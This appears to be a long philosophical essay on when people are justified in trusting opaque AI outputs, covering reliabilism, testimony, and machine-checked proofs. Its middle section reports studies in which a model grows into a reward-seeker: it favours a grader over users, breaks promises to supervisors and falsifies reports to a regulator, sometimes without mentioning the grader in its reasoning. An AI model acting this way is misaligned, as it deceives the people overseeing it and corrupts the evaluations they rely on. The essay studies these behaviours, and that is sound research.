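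He illustrates all three with BenevolentAI, a system that identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for Covid-19. Its search method had a good record, and it drew on accepted knowledge about genes, diseases and drugs. After the announcement, other researchers pointed out that the drug might weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The scientists who had proposed the drug accepted limits on when to rely on the system, and further laboratory work supported their original belief. Durán counts this debate as part of what made the system reliable.

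Other systems show why accuracy needs this kind of context. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations were close to those of local doctors. Another system correctly classified pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. Doctors could easily misread this result because they tend to assume that such a system compares patients who receive the same care, but the patients with asthma had received different care.

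### A face classifier with a score of 0.95

Durán's main example of a high score that justifies nothing is a neural network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, built in 2016. They gave it more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people convicted of crimes or wanted for them. The network sorted the faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with an AUC of 0.954. Wu and Zhang announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

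AUC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A classifier of this kind gives every face a score, and its user chooses a threshold above which a face counts as criminal. A lower threshold flags more of the criminals but also more of the non-criminals. The ROC curve plots the share of criminals flagged against the share of non-criminals flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen criminal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

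The AUC can differ from the share of faces the classifier gets right. Suppose that two criminals score 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-criminals score 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a criminal with a non-criminal, and the criminal has the higher score in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. But the classifier gets two of the four people right with a threshold of 0.5, and three with a threshold of 0.3. Durán mistakenly infers from 0.954 that the network was right about 95 per cent of the time, but his argument doesn't depend on that inference.

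To test whether the network was just fitting noise, Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained it again. Its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about what guessing would give. This suggests that the real labels were correlated with some pattern in the photographs, but it doesn't show that the pattern had anything to do with crime.

Durán gives several reasons for dismissing the score. Researchers can obtain high accuracy by choosing their data and tuning the network's settings. Ptolemy's astronomy made accurate predictions although it was wrong about how the planets move. His main reason is that who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network contained no theory of these. Durán calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis". He concludes that facial traits gave Wu and Zhang no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, however accurate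 the network was.

The words "however accurate" are hard to reconcile with reliabilism. If the network would be right about nearly everyone over an appropriate range of cases, it is a reliable process, and a reliabilist has to say that it justifies belief. Durán could mean that justification requires a connection to established theory as well as reliability, but then reliability isn't enough. Or he could mean that the lack of theory is *evidence* that the network isn't reliable, because nothing suggests that its success would carry over to other people and other photographs.

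The second reading seems better because it fits Durán's doubt about whether the network would do as well on larger and more varied data. It also makes the case similar to that of the Covid detector that relied on the space above patients' shoulders. But on this reading the score is still evidence, even though other things we know outweigh it.

The choice between these readings matters a great deal for AI interpreters because there is little established theory about what a goal looks like inside a neural network. If theory is a requirement, no interpreter that looks for goals there can justify belief until someone develops that theory, whereas better test results can make up for its absence if theory is a form of evidence.

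### Alvarado's three challenges

Alvarado's *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024) raises three problems for the theory. One is how warrant passes from whatever is supposed to make a system reliable to the system's output. Most of Durán's indicators concern something other than the system itself, such as the skill of the engineers or the history of a technique. Excellent engineers sometimes build bad software, so it is unclear how far their skill justifies trusting a particular program.

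Durán answers with a comparison to the microscope, which owes its reliability to the laws of optics, the skill of the observer and a community able to judge what the observer reports. This works for microscopes because optics explains how a well-made lens produces a faithful image. No comparable theory connects good engineering practice with the truth of a trained network's outputs, so someone has to test whether systems built this way tend to be right. Validation is therefore especially important among the indicators, because it examines the outputs themselves.

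Alvarado also argues that features inside an artefact are necessary for its reliability. The University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms* reports that pigeons and algorithms can both quickly learn to detect cancerous masses on X-rays. Alvarado thinks that neither is a reason to get rid of radiologists, and a reliabilist can agree. A pigeon's record may justify a doctor in believing its verdict on one more X-ray of the same kind, but she can't learn from that record what the pigeon is responding to or which X-rays will confuse it.

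Durán can reply that his indicators already include a system's architecture, its training data and the theories built into it. But these are facts about the inside of the system, so he would be conceding most of the objection. He would be left with the weaker claim that nobody has to trace how the system computed a particular output.

The last challenge is that errors can themselves be opaque. When a neural network goes wrong, its users may be unable to tell whether the fault is in the program, the method or a change in the world. Durán has a possible answer in his work on rare serious errors, which he traces to an indicator that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. For example, if a face recognition system fails when people start wearing masks, the indicators that supported it held only for uncovered faces. Users can suspend their reliance on it for masked faces without giving it up altogether.

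This is good advice once someone has noticed an error. Travellers complain when a border system mistakes them for someone else, but a hidden goal that an interpreter overlooks prompts no complaint, so the reviewer may never have an error to trace.

### Believing a score and acting on it

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing a model's output, but they argue that it can't morally justify using the output to make decisions about people's lives. They discuss COMPAS, an algorithm that scores how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. These scores influence decisions about release. A prisoner can't dispute the score or add circumstances that the model leaves out. The model may accurately predict the rate of rearrest among 10,000 similar people, but its score can't provide a reason why this person in particular would reoffend.

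They therefore require that people can contest a decision and that someone is accountable for it. A black box provides neither, so they want institutions to add human procedures that provide both.

Computational reliabilism can meet part of this demand, because its second step requires reasons, which can be contested. A prisoner's lawyer could ask whether anyone had validated COMPAS on people like her client, and could win the point. But this would still not let the prisoner present his own circumstances, and no success rate makes anyone answerable for the outcome. The objection does not refute the theory as an account of belief, but it does mean that a reviewer can be justified in believing "no hidden goal" without having settled whether the company may release the model.

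### Where the chain of reasons ends

The second step creates a difficulty that Durán and Formanek acknowledge in a footnote. If a simulation needs reliable sources, and we need reasons to consider those sources reliable, those reasons may rest on further methods that need reasons too. Durán and Formanek write that they cannot say where the chain ends.

Simple process reliabilism avoids the problem because, on that view, a believer doesn't have to show that her process is reliable. Computational reliabilists can't give the same answer without giving up their second step. If they say that reasons stop being required at some point, they have to explain why reasons are still required earlier, for relying on the simulation itself.

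Chains often end at something that people can check without another opaque instrument. A forecaster can test a weather model by comparing yesterday's forecast with yesterday's rain. She could still doubt her rain gauge, but that doubt would not be about computers. This suggests, as a modest answer to the footnote, that the chain has gone far enough when it reaches methods we would rely on anyway. The answer works for forecasts and for the Italian epidemic models, provided that someone eventually counts the people who fell ill. It is much less clear what could provide a similar check for hidden goals.

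### Users, stakes and certifiers

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, revise the theory in three ways. They begin with the fact that a computer's output isn't yet anyone's belief. Suppose a rescue robot's screen displays "door, 100%". An inexperienced user may conclude that the robot is certainly facing a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The program does the same thing in both cases, but only the second user forms beliefs reliably, so reliability is a property of the machine and its user together.

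Their main example is a robot that maps radiation for the police. It detects radiation from solid objects, so an officer who uses it in a contaminated laboratory may overlook radiation from other sources. Gamma rays can also mask alpha and beta rays on the map. The officer's beliefs will be reliable only if she knows these limits.

Durán had already said that the process includes the wider setting in which people design and use an algorithm. Schmidt and Blatt work out what follows from that, and they seem right. A company therefore can't establish an interpreter's reliability once and for all, because a reviewer who takes "no hidden goal detected" to mean "no hidden goal" forms a different belief from one who knows what the interpreter can't detect.

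The second revision concerns how reliable a process must be. Schmidt and Blatt say that true beliefs must at least outnumber false ones, and that the threshold rises with the moral stakes. They appeal to a well-known pair of cases in epistemology. On a Friday afternoon, you see a long queue at your bank and decide to come back on Saturday, because you remember that the bank is open then. If little depends on it, most people would say you know the bank will be open, but if a missed payment would be disastrous, many would say you don't know until you have checked. Philosophers call this influence of practical matters on knowledge "pragmatic encroachment".

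Some philosophers deny that the stakes affect how justified a belief is. They would say that when the stakes are high, you need more assurance before acting on the belief. The reviewer doesn't have to settle this dispute, since both sides tell her to ask for more evidence before a risky release.

There is a simple formula in decision theory for the threshold, though Schmidt and Blatt don't give one. Suppose that acting on a true verdict brings a benefit of 1 and acting on a false one does harm of size L. If p is the probability that the verdict is true, the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected harm when p is greater than L/(1 + L). When L is 1, p has to exceed one half, which matches Schmidt and Blatt's minimum. When L is 99, it has to exceed 99 per cent. L is much harder to estimate if the false verdict concerns an AI model with a hidden goal.

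The third revision is about who does the checking. Most users of a system, and nearly everyone else it affects, can't assess its reliability themselves. Schmidt and Blatt want them to depend on certifiers, institutions that apply recognised standards under constant scrutiny from other experts. (Certification here means an institution's approval, not a certificate that a program can check.) Schmidt and Blatt think people are usually justified in trusting such institutions in liberal democracies, where free speech helps to expose misconduct.

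Certifiers need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, a document that describes a system's main parts, how they interact, the important design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. They base this requirement on Alvarado's argument that people need some idea of where errors could come from. Schmidt and Blatt also recommend tests similar to clinical trials.

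Certification would help a reviewer who can't run such tests herself, but the certifiers need grounds for their own judgment. They are also human, so the interpreter is essentially opaque to them too. They can use a construction model to find out how a company trained the interpreter, but not what the interpreter learned. Their approval is therefore about as reliable as the tests it is based on.

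### How much externalism is left

Durán's claim that the justification comes from outside the algorithm was never entirely accurate, because his indicators include architecture and training data. It is even less accurate once certifiers have to see a construction model. The revised theory is close to Creel's moderate transparency view, which requires only partial insight. The two views still differ on whether a person must have some insight into how the system produced the particular output she believes.

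Schmidt and Blatt describe computational reliabilism as a hybrid of externalism and internalism, because it requires both that the process be reliable and that the believer have reasons to think so. Norman and Truetemp had no such reasons, so their cases are not counterexamples to this view.

Requiring actual reliability has an awkward consequence. Two reviewers might read equally good test reports, consult equally respected certifiers and accept the same verdict from different interpreters, one of which is reliable while the other has a flaw that none of the tests could have revealed. According to the theory, only the reviewer who used the reliable interpreter has a justified belief, although the other was just as careful and has reasons that look just as good to her.

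A reliabilist can accept this and say that the second reviewer is blameless but unjustified. That position is coherent, and it captures the important fact that she is relying on a bad instrument. But it can't guide her, because she can't tell which of the two reviewers she is. She can decide what to believe using only the reasons available to her, and if she is like most people, nearly all of these are things other people have told her.

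## The view that a machine's finding may be accepted as one accepts an expert's word

People seldom check the record of someone who tells them something. If a stranger at a bus stop says the last bus has gone, you will probably believe her without knowing how often she is right about buses. The philosopher Tyler Burge defended this habit in *Content Preservation* (1993). According to his acceptance principle, you may accept what someone presents as true if you understand it, unless you have stronger reasons not to. You don't need evidence that the speaker is reliable or the ability to explain why you may believe her.

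Burge calls this permission an entitlement. He uses "justification" only when the believer could give reasons for her belief, but many writers on computers use the word more broadly and would call both kinds of belief justified.

Burge defends the principle, which may look like a licence for gullibility, on the ground that one function of reason is to present truths. A message that makes sense usually comes from a rational source, or from something a rational being set up, so it can be presumed true unless there is evidence against it. Liars reason too, but Burge replies that they turn reason against this function for the sake of a private interest, so lying, unlike telling the truth, needs a special explanation.

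In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Burge extended the principle to machines. Computers had by then helped to prove the four-colour theorem by checking more cases than a mathematician could check by hand. Burge disagreed with philosophers who concluded that running the program is an experiment, and that people believe such a theorem partly on its evidence. A mathematician on page ten of a proof depends on her memory of page one, but her memory only keeps the earlier result available and is not one of the proof's premises. Burge thinks that another person's word can play a similar part, and so can a computer's output. On his view, this is possible even if the computer has no mind, because people with minds built it.

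That last step is easier to accept for a program whose rules people wrote than for a trained network, which learned its procedure. Language models also weaken the first step of Burge's argument. They produce well-formed sentences whether or not those sentences are true, so we have little reason to believe an AI interpreter's verdict just because it makes sense.

### From proofs to simulations

Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms extended Burge's idea from mathematics to empirical science in 2014. Scientists can learn something new about a storm from a simulation, even though the computer has not observed any weather. Barberousse and Vorms argue that the warrant for the result comes from the hypotheses and data that scientists put into the model. The computation passes this warrant on, and scientists are entitled to rely on it to do so, much as they rely on memory or on a colleague's word.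 They can lose the entitlement if, for example, someone finds a bug.

John Symons and Ramón Alvarado rejected this account in 2019. They think default acceptance suits everyday life, where nobody could check everything, but that science has stricter standards. They also deny that a simulation simply passes on what scientists put in. Modellers have to replace smooth quantities with grids of numbers and add makeshift fixes, and any of these changes can introduce an error. Symons and Alvarado therefore want trust in a simulation to rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory.

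Critics of this view don't think computers have earned the default acceptance that people give to experts. Most patients know roughly how someone becomes a cardiologist and that she can lose her licence, but a new simulation has no comparable background. The pocket calculator, whose answers everybody accepts without checking, is a poor precedent for an AI interpreter, which has only begun to be tested. Calculators have been tested against arithmetic for decades, and users benefit from those tests even if they have never seen them.

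### Someone who can answer for the work

People can also ask an expert to defend what she says. John Hardwig argued in 1985 that scientists constantly depend on other experts because those experts hold much of the evidence. One of his examples was a particle physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Hardwig thought we could say either that only the group knows the result, or that each physicist knows it even though she relies on trust in her colleagues for much of the evidence.

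In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) calls the position that grew out of this argument the necessary trust view. It concerns the kind of trust a climber places in a partner, which is more than reliance on a rope. A colleague can invent data or steal an idea. Scientists limit the risk with peer review, training and records that others can inspect, but they also have to trust the reviewers and record keepers.

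This account of trust also covers instruments, as long as somebody understands them. When we cross a bridge, we trust the engineers who built it. Likewise, a biologist who doesn't know how her microscope works can trust its designers, who do know and can answer for it. Koskinen argues that we can't trust essentially opaque AI in this way, because nobody can answer for its output. The system isn't a responsible agent, and none of its users or developers fully grasps how it arrived at that output.

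Among other things, they would have to answer for a choice of values. Researchers constantly decide which mistakes to risk, and their colleagues have to trust that these decisions are acceptable. An AI interpreter has to balance the risk of missing hidden goals against the risk of raising false alarms. If training sets that balance without anyone choosing it, a reviewer has nobody to ask why it was set that way.

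Koskinen considers whether a scientist and her AI system could form a single extended agent, with the scientist answering for both. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow for such agents if the person can respond when something goes wrong. Koskinen points out that a scientist would probably notice if an image classifier called a seagull a toaster, but not if it made a subtler mistake. Andy Clark drops the requirement because he thinks nobody monitors her own memory in this way. In science, however, people do check memory. Historians don't accept recollections without question, and a scientist has to justify her claim publicly, without relying on what went on in her head. Koskinen concludes that no existing account accommodates both the necessary trust view and the way scientists now use AI.

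Peters replied that January in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* (2024), published in the *Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective*. He notes that much of the AI used in science is simple enough to understand. For the rest, he distinguishes two senses of taking responsibility for a system, one that requires fully understanding how it works inside and one that requires only being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable.

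Koskinen's argument requires the first meaning, which Peters considers far too strong. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old does, though they can't follow what happens in his brain. Scientists don't fully understand their own minds either, so under this meaning no scientist could take responsibility for her own conclusions. Peters also worries that AI companies could use the opacity of their products as an excuse.

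Peters quotes Koskinen's May 2024 response at length in *Living with Uncertainty*. Koskinen says that developers can be morally and even legally responsible for building tools they can't vouch for, but that science also needs someone who can explain, on request, the criteria behind individual classifications. This distinction seems right, and the example of the child supports it. A father who pays for a broken window takes responsibility for the damage without confirming his son's story about how it broke. The reviewer needs someone who can do the equivalent of confirming the story.

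In his second reply, Peters describes a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She justifies the diagnosis by citing the plaques she saw, her training on thousands of scans and the high accuracy of her past diagnoses. Nobody asks her for a complete account of her thinking. Peters argues that explanation tools can supply similar reasons for an AI system's output, and that developers can test these tools, for example by masking the features a tool highlights and seeing whether the system's performance drops. Some uncertainty would remain, but he thinks trust comes in degrees.

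Peters has shown that complete transparency is the wrong standard. His Alzheimer's example is less helpful for hidden goals, because researchers know far less about how patterns inside a network relate to goals than doctors know about how plaques relate to the disease. The remaining reasons to accept the interpreter's findings are its training and its record, which a computational reliabilist would also ask for.

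Jakob Ortmann's 2025 paper *Of Opaque Oracles*, a direct reply to Koskinen, denies that the problem is new. He argues that scientists rely on AlphaFold2 but trust the people who tested it. The testers can vouch for how they compared its predictions with structures measured in laboratories, so scientists are still ultimately trusting people who can answer for their work.

This is the best reply to Koskinen, and it works for AlphaFold2, but it depends on having a laboratory measurement to compare with. If a company tests its interpreter on models whose goals it already knows, its staff can answer for those tests. They may, however, have no more evidence than the reviewer does about whether the results carry over to the model under review.

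### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that relying on deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, is unlike any familiar kind of reliance. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on it, but asks what justifies them and rejects three possible answers.

The first is a record of success. Developers usually test a network on data from the same source as its training data. Many networks can do equally well on such a test but behave very differently in use. And in some fields, unusual cases are so common and varied that a test can't include enough of them.

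Duede argues that people lack the grounds for relying on a trained network that they have for relying on scientific instruments or simulations. People can rely on an instrument even before they have a theory of it, because a physical process connects its reading to the world. When a radioactive particle enters a Geiger counter, it frees an electron, which frees others in a cascade, and the device detects the resulting charge. Seventeenth-century astronomers used telescopes without knowing how lenses magnify. Scientists rely on simulations because they know the mathematical principles behind the procedure and the conditions under which those principles apply. In Duede's view, a trained network's output doesn't depend on a physical process that links it to the thing it describes, and nobody knows what principles its learned procedure follows.

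Relying on a network also differs from relying on an expert. Suppose a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist can't follow the proof, but he knows that the mathematician is respected and that referees have approved her paper. Duede calls these higher-order reasons, because they are reasons to think that good reasons exist. They are enough for the physicist only because someone can examine the proof. As Hardwig put it, the chain of appeals to authority "must end somewhere", with a person who has the evidence. Even if a network has reasons for its outputs, Duede says, nobody can evaluate them.

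The telescope is an awkward example for Duede because it suggests that biologists could find out by trial where a network works, as astronomers could with an instrument no one had explained. He answers briefly that experimental calibration is for physical instruments, whereas a network is a mathematical function. This is unconvincing because people can also test a function on known cases.

A better answer is that lenses behave smoothly. When a star moves slightly, its image does too, so testing a few positions reveals a lot about those in between. A network's output, however, can change abruptly. Koskinen describes a small printed patch, designed by Brown and colleagues in 2018, that looks to people like a jumble of colours. Image classifiers tended to label any picture containing the patch as a toaster, whatever else it showed. Testing a classifier on thousands of ordinary photographs would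 not have revealed this.

Other philosophers focus on the fact that machines now express their findings in sentences. Elizabeth Fricker says that a thermometer doesn't testify to the temperature, and she regards recorded announcements as fake testimony. She still thinks that a traveller can believe an automated airport announcement, because it relays something known. An interpreter's verdict doesn't meet this condition, because nobody knew whether the model had a hidden goal before the interpreter reported "no hidden goal".

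Ernest Sosa sees less of a difference between people and instruments. In his view, we learn from both because their outputs regularly indicate the truth. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) objects that people say many false things, so if testimony had to be generally reliable, nobody would learn anything from it. The paper proposes an intermediate category, quasi-testimony, for machine outputs that resemble assertions.

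Freiman and Miller list four differences between quasi-testimony and human testimony. Machines don't assert things playfully or imaginatively, and they can't easily move to a context for which nobody programmed them. Language models have since made both points outdated. The other two still matter. Machines make different kinds of errors from people, such as going badly wrong because of a tiny change in the input, and they lack the moral standing of a human speaker. The difference in errors matters more to a reviewer, because her sense of when a speaker is confused or bluffing comes from experience with people.

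Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, suggests classifying beliefs by how the recipient treats the output. A recipient who takes it at face value treats the AI as a testifier, while one who interprets it first treats the AI as an instrument. People also interpret each other's words. When a friend who is always late says she is five minutes away, you may expect her in fifteen. Similarly, a reviewer who treats "no hidden goal" as a reading would ask what that sentence usually indicates when this interpreter produces it. Bell, in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, recommends modelling AI systems as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are. That may be useful for some questions, but it would be misleading here if it included the presumption that the speaker is sincere.

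Iizuka also shows that an unreliable source can be useful to someone with good judgment. Suppose that 60 of an AI system's 100 claims are true, and that its user recognises 90 per cent of the true ones and 90 per cent of the false ones. She accepts 54 true claims and 4 false ones, so about 93 per cent of the claims she accepts are true. If she could only guess, she would accept 30 true claims and 20 false ones, so 60 per cent would be true, the same share as if she had accepted everything. The reviewer is close to guessing, since she has little independent ability to recognise a false report about a model's goals.

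### What would defeat default acceptance

An entitlement to accept a claim lasts only until there is a good enough reason to doubt it. Philosophers call such a reason a defeater, and John Pollock distinguished two types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. The reviewer has one if an interpreter reports no hidden goal and she then finds that the model steers every purchase to one supplier. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the source is a poor guide, whether or not the claim is true. She would have one if she learned that the interpreter gives the same result for every model.

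A machine's opacity alone doesn't seem to be a reason not to accept its findings, because other people's minds are opaque too and we still believe what they say. Burge's remarks about lying suggest a better reason. He thinks a speaker's private interest can explain why she says something false, and the nearest thing to such an interest in an AI system is whatever its training rewarded.

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards instead of what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a well-behaved model act alike whenever the grader rewards what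 the developers want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* gives an example from a late stage of training OpenAI's o3 model. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader was rewarding even numbers, and the model answered "4".

Examples like this are suggestive, but a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed before testing them, where "believed" means only that the models recalled the information and acted on it. They made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. No document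 described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used comprehensions. If the first copy uses them much more often than the second, the model is favouring the grader's preference over the users'.

The design depends on the conflict between the two parties. In earlier trials, the documents gave only one party's preferences, and the models inferred those of the others. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, was given documents stating that European law favoured comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership supported European law and started using comprehensions.

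To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over them. The researchers think this version had learned less thoroughly to please its party. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points in one, compared with 33 in the original model, and 15 points in the other, compared with 2.

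They then applied the method to four stages of an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its choices between the other parties changed much less.

The most important experiment for the reviewer concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. One copy had read that the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other had read the reverse. Early in training, the first copy broke the promise 40 per cent of the time and the second 24 per cent. Late in training, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. The late model showed a similarly large gap in a second experiment, on whether it would falsify reports to a regulator.

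A good record in honesty tests can be misleading if the model has learned that the tests reward honesty. Much of the honesty of the copy that broke 9 per cent of its promises depended on what the model had learned about the grader. An evaluator who saw only that copy might reasonably have missed this and called the model honest.

These results show that reinforcement learning can produce a system whose honesty depends heavily on what it predicts a grader will reward. They don't establish that any AI interpreter on the market is a reward-seeker, and safety training might have reduced the effect. The results come from one training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The invented documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend.

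For an interpreter, the danger is greatest when nobody can check its answer. If its developers train it on models whose goals they know, the grader can reward correct reports, so a reward-seeker will do well by reporting accurately. When it examines a new model, no grader has the right answer, and a reward-seeking interpreter might produce whatever report it expects to be graded highly, perhaps a thorough and confident one. A person would also find the errors in such a report harder to spot. In Iizuka's example, suppose the user still accepts 54 of the 60 true claims but rejects only 12 of the 40 false ones because they are more persuasive. The share of true claims among those she accepts falls from 93 to 66 per cent.

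Reading the interpreter's reasoning would help only to a limited extent. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two stages of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of transcripts, the model acted this way without mentioning the grader. Billy Wheeler has proposed that a machine counts as a testifier if it can deceive or withhold information when the situation calls for it. By that criterion, the late o3 model is more plausibly a testifier than a thermometer is, but the same ability is also a reason not to presume that the model is sincere.

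How much doubt this creates depends on what the reviewer knows. If you hear that a few people in a large city are paid to mislead tourists, you can still believe the stranger at the bus stop. The reviewer's position is worse, because she may know that the company trained its interpreter by reinforcement learning, that such training can produce reward-seekers, and that the company wants to release the model. Together, these facts seem enough to defeat a default entitlement to believe the verdict. She may still be justified in believing it, but she would need positive evidence that the interpreter is reliable.

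The company could provide some of that evidence by applying the method of Højmark and colleagues to the interpreter. It would train one copy on documents in which graders reward finding hidden goals and developers prefer clean reports, and a second on documents in which these preferences are reversed. Both copies would examine the same target models. If their verdicts differed systematically in the direction each copy's graders preferred, the reviewer would have a strong undercutting defeater. If they agreed, she would have less reason to worry about reward-seeking, though Højmark and colleagues warn that agreement may only mean that the documents failed to change what the model believed.

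## The view that a finding should carry a proof that a simple program can check

The fourth view is that a machine's finding should come with a proof that a simple program can check. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes some effort, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them and see that 8,051 is not prime. The two numbers are a simple certificate, and they would be just as good coming from a liar, because nobody has to trust the person who found them. This kind of proof would suit a reviewer who worries that an AI interpreter is a reward-seeker that has learned to please its grader, because the reviewer could check the proof without trusting the interpreter.

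### A proof that nobody could survey

The view grew out of a dispute about colouring maps. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if there were one, would contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then confirmed, for each arrangement, that a map containing it could not be the smallest. These checks took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, and nobody could repeat them by hand.

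The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Earlier proofs were surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could read and check them, but this one depended on a report that a machine had run and produced a certain result, which made it more like an experiment. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius named Simon. At first Simon gives proofs they can follow, but later he only announces results, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in an argument. Tymoczko thought that "by computer" was the same kind of step, and that we can accept it while finding "Simon says" bizarre only because we have strong evidence that computers are reliable and no such evidence about Simon.

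The main reply, from 1980, is that this was nothing new. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that someone who does a long sum by hand also relies on an empirical belief, namely that she is careful at sums. Paul Teller argued that surveyability lets people find out that they have a proof, but isn't part of what makes it a proof.

This seems right about the concept of proof, but it leaves open Tymoczko's practical question of what reason mathematicians had to think that this program had done this calculation correctly. Burge would let them accept the output by default. Georges Gonthier gave them a better reason in 2005, when he completed a version of the whole proof, including the computer's part, that a proof assistant could check.

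### Separating the search from the check

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes the aim as checking proofs exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians mostly use the proof assistant Lean, with Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

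Someone first writes the claim in Lean's language, using definitions from Mathlib. A person or an AI system then looks for a proof by any method, including guesswork. The search must produce a *proof term*, a complete record of the inferences. In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking a proof is therefore much like checking that a program meant to return a number returns a number and not text.

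A small program called the kernel does this checking and rejects the term if any step breaks the rules. As long as the kernel is correct, mistakes in everything else, including the AI system that wrote the proof, cannot let a false theorem through. People who doubt the kernel can export the proof term and check it with a kernel that somebody else wrote. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) counts 36 checkers on a public site.

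According to MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*, the core of one proof checker has over 1,000 lines, or over 5,000 with the modules it imports. Symons and Horner estimate that even 1,000 lines contain far too many paths for anyone to test them all. But experts can read 5,000 lines and try to prove that the program is correct. A small checker therefore reduces the regress of programs that test programs to something people can manage, but doesn't eliminate it.

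In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), the computer scientist Robert Pollack separated two questions that remain after a machine has checked a proof. The first is whether the recorded proof is a derivation under the system's rules, a formal question that a simple independent checker can answer. The second is whether the formal theorem means what people take it to mean. No program can answer that, because the informal meaning exists only in mathematicians' minds and textbooks. A person has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, but can skip anything that appears only in the proof.

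### Seventeen million lines about prime numbers

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. If he was right, mathematicians have the best possible bound on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

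Levent Alpöge, who works as a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with the company's AI, Claude, and published it on 20 November 2026 as Lean code, without a paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the code at 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no comments. Alpöge also had a prose version, which he called slop and chose not to publish. He gave its length as more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. A reader who checked one line of the code a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 140 years to finish, so the proof was essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense.

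Eight days earlier, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. Only the question about what the statement means is informal in Pollack's sense.

Buzzard shows that a formal statement can easily fail to match the informal one. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. One natural way to write this in Lean is wrong, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

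A Mathlib contributor, not Alpöge, had added the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis years before, "just for fun". Under this definition, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains the exception for 1. The zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean has a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one, about −0.977. David Loeffler's first version lacked the exception, and would have been trivially false if the assigned value had been 0. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem, as Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).

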